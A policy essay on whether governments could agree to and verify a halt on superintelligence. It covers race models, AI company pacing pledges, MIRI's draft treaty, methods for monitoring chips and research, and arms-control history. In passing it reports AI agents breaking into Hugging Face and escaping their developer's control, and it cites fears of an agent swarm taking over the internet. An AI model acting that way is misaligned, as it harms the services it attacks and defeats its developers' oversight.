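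Convincing both leaders of the danger may not be enough to stop them racing. Suppose both privately put the risk at 20 per cent, but each sees only a 30 per cent chance that the other agrees. If each needs that chance to be at least 40 per cent before holding back, both race. Each then takes the other's racing as further evidence that the other is unconvinced. A campaign that worked through confidential briefings could leave two governments in this position, so leaders have to show each other their conviction in a way that an unconvinced leader would be unwilling to copy.

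### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner takes, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Each team would most like to build a safe AI itself, and the greater the enmity between teams, the more it minds a rival building one instead.

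In equilibrium, every team takes fewer precautions than would be best for everyone. *Racing to the precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that sees a rival close behind knows it can take few precautions without losing its lead, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to cut precautions to the minimum.

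In this model, teams cannot agree to stop, and a disaster is never worse for a team than total defeat by a bitter enemy. These assumptions suit leaders who have not been persuaded of the danger. The model cannot represent leaders who would rather lose than risk extinction, so its bleak results are a poor guide to what such leaders would do.

Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' premises that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first, but they reach a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that a race would then be so dangerous for everyone that neither state would want to build superintelligence if it expected the other to abstain. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance problem.

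In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative scores, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A state that defects alone gets 2, and the one it betrays gets 0. By the same reasoning as before, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) that the other will. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these numbers. Their general point is that the wider the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race, the less certain each side has to be that the other will cooperate.

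Another example in the same paper shows how much depends on the scores. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. A president who saw Chinese domination this way would be very hard to reassure, even after accepting everything the campaign had said about losing control.

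Katzke and Futerman reply that this simple calculation omits other dangers of the race. If spies can steal the results, the rival keeps up and the leader gains little, but if they can't, the rival has a reason to attack before the project finishes. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

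The model still assumes the outcome that a persuasion campaign is meant to produce, in which both governments understand what superintelligence would mean and each can see that the other is rational. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state in this position would race if it thought its rival was racing.

### When the state that is behind keeps going

Roussel and colleagues try to cover both kinds of game in one model. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, one state (the frontrunner) is ahead of another (the laggard), and each chooses whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses makes its AI completely safe but loses time. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the value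 of winning, uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe victory.

Both states race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be low. If they think it would be very high, each pauses regardless of what the other does. In between, they face an assurance problem, in which they pause if they trust each other. If one state has a large lead, however, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

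Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6, but a state would pause against a racing rival only if C reached about 8.9. These figures assume evenly matched states that count defeat as a total loss and have fairly little doubt about what superintelligence requires. Persuading their leaders that catastrophe is twice or even five times as bad as victory is good (a C of 2 or 5) would therefore still leave each state willing to pause only if it trusted its rival to do the same. With twice as much doubt about the technology, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins.

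The laggard is harder to persuade than the frontrunner. Suppose that the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both took the same precautions. With the other assumptions as before, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard races against a pausing frontrunner until C reaches about 3.6. If both governments put C at 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, even though they are equally worried. The laggard does so because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12 to about 38 per cent.

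A "pause" in this model is also easier to accept than the halt MIRI wants. The pause ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence, whereas MIRI's halt could last for decades, and nobody knows whether a safe superintelligence would follow. The model also has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. But real governments can stop for a month, watch what the other side does and start again, which makes stopping first less risky than in the model. This helps less when one side may be only a month from building superintelligence.

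Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control as costly. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, new government institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. They also model the cost of catastrophe as an objective fact on which both governments agree, and leave differences in belief to future research. But a persuasion campaign tries to change beliefs, and it may convince only one of the two governments.

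### What worried company leaders say

No head of government has yet been convinced enough to test these models. The heads of AI companies provide some indirect evidence. Several signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and they compete with one another for customers, staff and chips.

Leaders' support for stopping has mostly been conditional. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought he and Hassabis could agree on a slower pace if Chinese developers were unable to keep up. Anthropic was founded by people who feared AI, and in its Responsible Scaling Policy it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote the policy, and it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant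 lead over its competitors.

In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, says Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair objection to the pledge as a practical measure. But a company that would slow down if it could trust its rivals to do so might make the same pledge as one that only wants to look responsible, so the wording alone doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic is.

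After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, including those of some chief executives and chief scientists. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the letter's request that the United States support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories wanted these tools to exist in case slowing down ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter and expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

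Amodei (2026) wanted to begin sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. He feared that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

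Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others. Some of the coordination in the second would be legally difficult without government support, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called the companies' informal agreement a cartel. Amodei also said that pacing progress does not mean halting it.

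Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding capabilities from the public would barely affect the race between laboratories, since an unreleased AI can still help build the next one or escape.

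Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". In the worked example, this belief makes racing attractive, because a president who holds it sees a large prize and little risk. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Even a sincere appeal for joint restraint can look like a trick to a rival that is behind, because a slowdown might preserve the leader's advantage.

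Meanwhile the companies kept competing for customers. Within days of the essay, OpenAI released two models at half the price of the previous generation, and Anthropic released one about 40 per cent cheaper than its predecessor (Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*). A company can sell cheaper models for everyday work while delaying more dangerous ones, but the revenue also pays for the next round of training.

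### Companies that paused alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up some of their lead without waiting for their rivals to do the same, so competitive pressure does not always determine what companies do.

Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher safety standards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It had stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The article's headline suggests that Meta did not slow down.

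Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result. On 30 November he announced a further delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes laws to regulate the pace of AI development. Without such laws, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

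Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to security and safety and planned to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These are real sacrifices if Anthropic's account is accurate. Amodei considered six weeks substantial in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

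Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone will decide when its security is good enough. It still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Smaller research projects continued throughout, and Anthropic released two new models in the same month.

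The six-week delay may have had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day rule would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but it makes sense that postponing one training run matters little while the rest of the research continues. A few weeks earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

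Investors do not seem to have punished the company. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but funds tracking a major share index also had to buy them that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the essay caused. Both companies also had commercial reasons for caution. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents in public, and Anthropic was protecting valuable software from thieves.

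The pauses therefore refute the claim that competition leaves a company no room for restraint, but they are consistent with the race models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a comfortable lead can take precautions without losing the race, and the unilateral pauses so far have lasted weeks or a few months, roughly as long as the leads that made them possible. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China still chose to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

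It is also unclear whether these company leaders count as convinced. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he does not make this depend on what rivals do. If he means it, he agrees with Yudkowsky that a developer should stop if nobody can make AI safe, and disagrees only about whether anyone can.

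In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it. If he would, he faces an assurance problem, and more trust in the other parties could lead him to stop. Mowshowitz suspects he would not. In that case Amodei would want to continue even with perfect trust, and someone would first have to change his mind about the danger.

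Unlike rival governments, rival companies can also be bound by a single law. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone in the industry complies. Congress could pass one that bound all American developers, and each would then have much less reason to fear that a domestic competitor would keep racing. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so their leaders would have to provide that assurance themselves.

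### Reykjavik, 1986

Leaders of rival states have met before with a shared wish to disarm. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held a summit in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Both sincerely disliked nuclear weapons, and they went much further than their advisers had expected. They discussed halving their long-range arsenals within five years. On the last afternoon, Reagan said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered that they could do it.

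Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop a missile shield based partly in space. Gorbachev wanted to confine its testing to laboratories for ten years. A country with a working shield might be able to attack first and survive whatever missiles the other side had left, and deep cuts would leave fewer of them. Reagan saw the shield as insurance against cheating, and compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on poison gas. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him and remarked that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies.

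Reagan and Gorbachev both already believed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. But each wanted protection in case the other broke his word, and what reassured one alarmed the other. They had less reason to cooperate than two leaders who thought that superintelligence would kill them both, since Reagan believed his missile shield would make Americans safer even if the Soviet Union never had one.

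The talks recovered in early 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on medium-range missiles had to wait for one on missile defence. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each country let the other's inspectors onto its territory. An agreement to cut long-range weapons took until 1991, and the United States never built the missile defence system that Reagan had refused to give up.

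## Whether a halt could be verified

For thirteen years, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed inspectors to stand at the gates of former missile factories, weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile and sometimes x-ray it. AI chips would be harder to monitor because a chip fits in a briefcase and does much the same arithmetic whether it is answering a customer's question or training a banned model. To verify a halt, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and what they are doing, and also watch for research that needs hardly any chips.

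### What MIRI's draft agreement would ban

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 shows how much checking a halt might need (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, but no treaty could recall the many existing models that developers have released openly.

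Developers had already trained models above the cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and by an estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using existing models, but they would need a special exemption to train a new one above the cap, for example for medical AI or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

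The agreement would also require governments to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that much computing power. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Anyone moving registered chips would have to give 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

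Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore carry out a run that needs permission, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

Finally, the agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which would make the other rules much harder to check. An international technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. The United States and China would oversee that body through an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions.

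Scher and colleagues believe these measures would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted them in 2025. But they admit it would be hard to rule out a secret state project, to find small clusters, or to detect research by a few people with ordinary computers.

A rational cheat will choose whichever violation inspectors are least likely to notice, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching misuse of a registered data centre but only a 40 per cent chance of finding a secret one, the whole system would be about 40 per cent effective.

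### Counting chips from the factory

Counting new chips looks fairly easy because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and sale to a registered data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

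Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty led by China, which does not recognise it as a state. However, it already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories. They also note that China is building up its own chip industry, so inspectors would have to monitor factories there too.

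Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Governments would have to work through several years of sales records, and some chips have left the legal market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The difference between those figures is enough chips to fill dozens of substantial data centres. Even a small error in the legal count would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, so a register that missed 1 per cent of that year's output would miss about 40,000.

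Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips rather than all of them. If 1 per cent of the chips on a register were missing from their racks, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one absence. Baker and colleagues propose random checks from a chip's manufacture to its destruction. These would detect the removal of chips from a registered site, but not chips that had never been on the register.

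Most of the tools for verifying a halt are ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established and video inspections as relatively established, though chip owners would find both intrusive. Audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies rent to customers are still new. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and the paper argues that checking where the chips end up would give governments practice for a wider agreement.

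Nearly all of this work concerns specialised AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves to later research whether someone could also use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

A large data centre is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and cooling adds to that. The training times and deadlines in the table below come from Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their theoretical speed.

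| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100 chips or more. Satellite images can show the substations and transmission lines that supply these sites, as well as the heat the sites give off. The chances of finding a cluster of 1,000 chips are unclear, and below 100 chips they may be quite poor. A cluster of 16 draws about as much power as an electric shower, so nobody will find it from its electricity use.

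Verification depends on whether a site small enough to escape notice could still train a dangerous model. Suppose that training one would take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is only a guess. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 chips would need about four months and 1,000 chips more than three years. To finish within a year, a project would need more than 3,000 chips. That number falls between the size of site that agencies can probably find and the size at which nobody is sure they can. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed.

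Satellites and electricity records mainly help inspectors decide where to look. People would supply much of the remaining evidence, since a data centre needs builders, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as researchers. Under MIRI's agreement, governments would protect informants from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Governments could also interview people who build and run data centres. None of this needs new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state that chose its staff for their loyalty.

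Inspectors would also need to get inside a suspicious building. The draft agreement allows up to twenty "challenge inspections" a year in each country, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another country could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But every member of the Executive Council has to approve each inspection, and at first the only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

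Refusing an inspection would make the other side suspicious, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than MIRI's draft because members cannot refuse a challenge inspection. But no member has ever requested one, so governments may not use a right to inspect even when they have it.

### Checking what registered chips are doing

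Since 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap in about three hours, monthly inspections of a large data centre would be of little use. Governments could begin physical inspections now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring by themselves. MIRI's agreement would therefore add permanent cameras and sensors to the inspectors' visits. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites around the world this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

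A camera can show that nobody has removed a chip, but not what the chip is calculating. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished one (inference). Inspectors could therefore get some help from requiring slow connections between chips, which would prevent large-scale training but still allow permitted services. This works only as long as nobody finds a way to train with much less communication, which is one reason MIRI wants to restrict research into such methods.

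In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind model. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of how it had trained that model. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training and check whether they got roughly the same result. A developer that had secretly trained something else would have snapshots it could not explain. The scheme would also require tracking chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored ones.

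Baker and colleagues build on this idea and add devices outside the chips. A network tap would record a random sample of the data passing between the chips, and power meters would measure how heavily the chips were being used. If an operator declared a light load of chatbot conversations but the chips used as much electricity as if they were busy all day, inspectors would ask what other work they were doing. Both countries would have to examine the devices first, because one side would worry about spying and the other about tampering. Inspectors could analyse the results on a guarded computer that revealed little more than whether the site had passed.

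Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some versions of these devices to existing data centres, but nobody has yet built or tested many of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the network method so that it does not need a processor both sides trust. It provides raw evidence of what registered chips have done, which inspectors would still have to interpret, and it does not address undeclared chips.

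The most thorough method would use security features inside the chips. A chip could sign a record of each job or refuse to run a forbidden one. If every chip worked this way, even a hidden cluster would be useless for prohibited training. But current chips are probably not secure enough for one great power to trust them when another possesses them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020, and that Intel listed 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and a competitor's security features. Manufacturers often can't fix such flaws after making the chip.

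This method would also take the longest to be ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a good version would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions available within months. They kept that estimate because they knew of no significant progress since. Production or retrofitting would then take more time. Baker and colleagues illustrate the possible cost with 4 million H100s, which would cost $120 billion to replace at $30,000 each. That figure is not an estimate for a whole treaty, and the number of chips in use has grown since. But owners replace AI chips every few years anyway, so governments would avoid much of the expense if they could wait.

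*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a scale of assurance for AI audits that Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed. The top level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Yet two rival states would probably want something close to that level before relying on each other's compliance.

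Under MIRI's agreement, chips that inspectors cannot check would be turned off. This is crude, but inspectors would find it much easier to confirm that a building is using no electricity than to work out what a busy data centre is calculating. Turning chips off would burden everyone who uses AI, including people whose uses are harmless.

Verification would also be harder if the AI systems running on permitted chips could do research. Power readings may look the same whether an existing model is designing better training methods or writing marketing copy. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research much, which made monitoring easier. A year later, Amodei said that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. Companies already scan conversations for signs that someone is making a biological weapon, and they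 could scan for AI research too. Proving to a foreign inspector that they had scanned everything would be much harder.

### Detecting banned research

The research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s. MIRI would leave clusters of up to twice that size unregistered. Scher (2026) says in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that he knows of no way to reliably find every eight-H100 cluster in the world.

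Inspectors could keep track of people instead. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI, and the draft agreement suggests that a few hundred are critical. Fifty interviewers who each saw two people a day for 200 days a year could question 20,000 researchers annually. That number of interviews is manageable, but nobody knows how many rule-breakers they would expose. Scher discusses lie detectors as an additional check, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

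Most researchers would presumably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. One per cent of 20,000 researchers is 200. They would probably not be the most talented 200, and would have to work without large computers or open discussion. But a state could give a secret group far more help than the group would get on its own.

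Testing an idea properly still takes a lot of computing power, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors could therefore review all training on registered clusters for methods that nobody had used before the ban. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, and inspectors could block the run. Scher considers this one of the most valuable measures. It would keep violators from using the world's largest computers to exploit secret discoveries, though it would not prevent the discoveries themselves.

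Scher lists 28 measures, some much closer to ready than others. Governments could soon set up whistleblower schemes and interviews. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Stationing auditors permanently in AI companies also has a precedent, as American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Automatic checks of a company's research code need more work, because inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could fool the AI doing the checking.

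Automation could undo much of this. A secret project now needs both skilled people and chips, and either could reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and there are no human researchers to interview or to become whistleblowers. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. For this reason he considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and he remains uncertain how easy verification would be overall.

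Checking research would also give governments new powers over scientists. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. A country whose citizens distrust their government might reject the treaty for that reason, even if most of them want a halt.

### Whether political will is all that is missing

Supporters of a halt can make a good case that verification is held up by a lack of political will. Scher and colleagues say that the political will to adopt their agreement does not yet exist. After 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every technical obstacle they identified. They believe that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three of these (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) need relatively little preparation, while the rest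 depend on further research. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from July 2025, likewise considered verification feasible for many kinds of agreement. If these assessments are right, persuasion is the main obstacle, because convinced leaders could fund the research still needed.

However, the RAND paper covers an easier task than MIRI's treaty requires. Its methods are for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, whereas MIRI's agreement covers clusters of just over 16 chips and some research that needs even fewer. Baker and colleagues largely leave out small-scale computing, partly because policing it would intrude on much more of ordinary life. They also doubt that any system could prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and algorithms will keep improving. They suggest using verification mainly to gain time for building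 defences, which is less than most supporters of a halt want.

Sceptics can also point out that even if a crisis suddenly convinced leaders, a well-funded programme to build secure chips would take years. In their open letter of July 2026, AI workers asked for tools to slow AI down, which suggests that the people who would have to use these tools do not think they are ready. Meanwhile, verification becomes harder because companies sell more chips, governments may begin to build secret data centres, and AI systems get better at research. Leaders persuaded in 2030 may therefore face a harder problem than they would have in 2025.

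For registered chips, verifying a halt is mainly a problem of cost. Leaders who were convinced a halt was needed could turn the chips off even without good monitoring, and could admit foreign inspectors to places that governments normally keep secret. Persuasion would help much less with a secret project that a government, or part of one, wanted to protect. Other countries could spend more on spies and satellites, but they could not be sure they had found everything.

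A halt could be verifiable enough for governments to agree to it but not enough to keep people safe. A leader deciding whether to join needs some confidence that rivals will comply, though as the worked example showed, a leader who is nearly certain of the danger does not need much. But ending the acute risk period requires that nobody builds a catastrophic AI. A 60 per cent chance of catching a secret project could be enough to get both governments to sign, but it would still leave a 40 per cent chance of missing the project.

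### The test-ban talks of 1958–63

The nuclear powers once had to decide how much of a nuclear test ban they could verify. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations. They thought it could detect underground nuclear explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, though inspectors would have to visit some sites to tell explosions from earthquakes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

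Within months, American scientists had studied data from their latest underground tests and concluded that earthquakes and explosions were harder to tell apart than the experts in Geneva had believed, which made a test ban look harder to verify. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy tried again to negotiate a ban after the Cuban missile crisis the following year. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering up to three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy's negotiators had reduced their demand to seven. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as potential spies, while Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members expected the Soviet Union to cheat.

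The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

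Those who think political will is the real obstacle can point out that the two sides were only four inspections apart. Two governments that wanted a complete ban badly enough could presumably have agreed on five. Sceptics can reply that even seven inspections would not have covered all the doubtful signals in a year, and that the technology took decades to become good enough. A 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons did not come into force until 1990, after negotiators had agreed on better verification. By the late 1990s, seismologists could detect explosions well below one kiloton in most places. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. The American Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because opponents still doubted that it could be verified.

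The 1963 test ban treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal, would be a dangerous model for AI. Governments might similarly ban what they can easily see, such as huge training runs, and leave small-scale research alone. Researchers would then have a strong reason to concentrate on small-scale work, as weapons designers did on underground tests. Those tests did not threaten to destroy the world, but small-scale AI research might eventually produce a superintelligence on a much smaller computer.

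### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments can also sign a complete ban without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspection agency. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult because vaccine and bioweapons factories use much of the same equipment. Many governments also thought biological weapons had little military value, so they saw less need for strict checks.

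The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove them wrong. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

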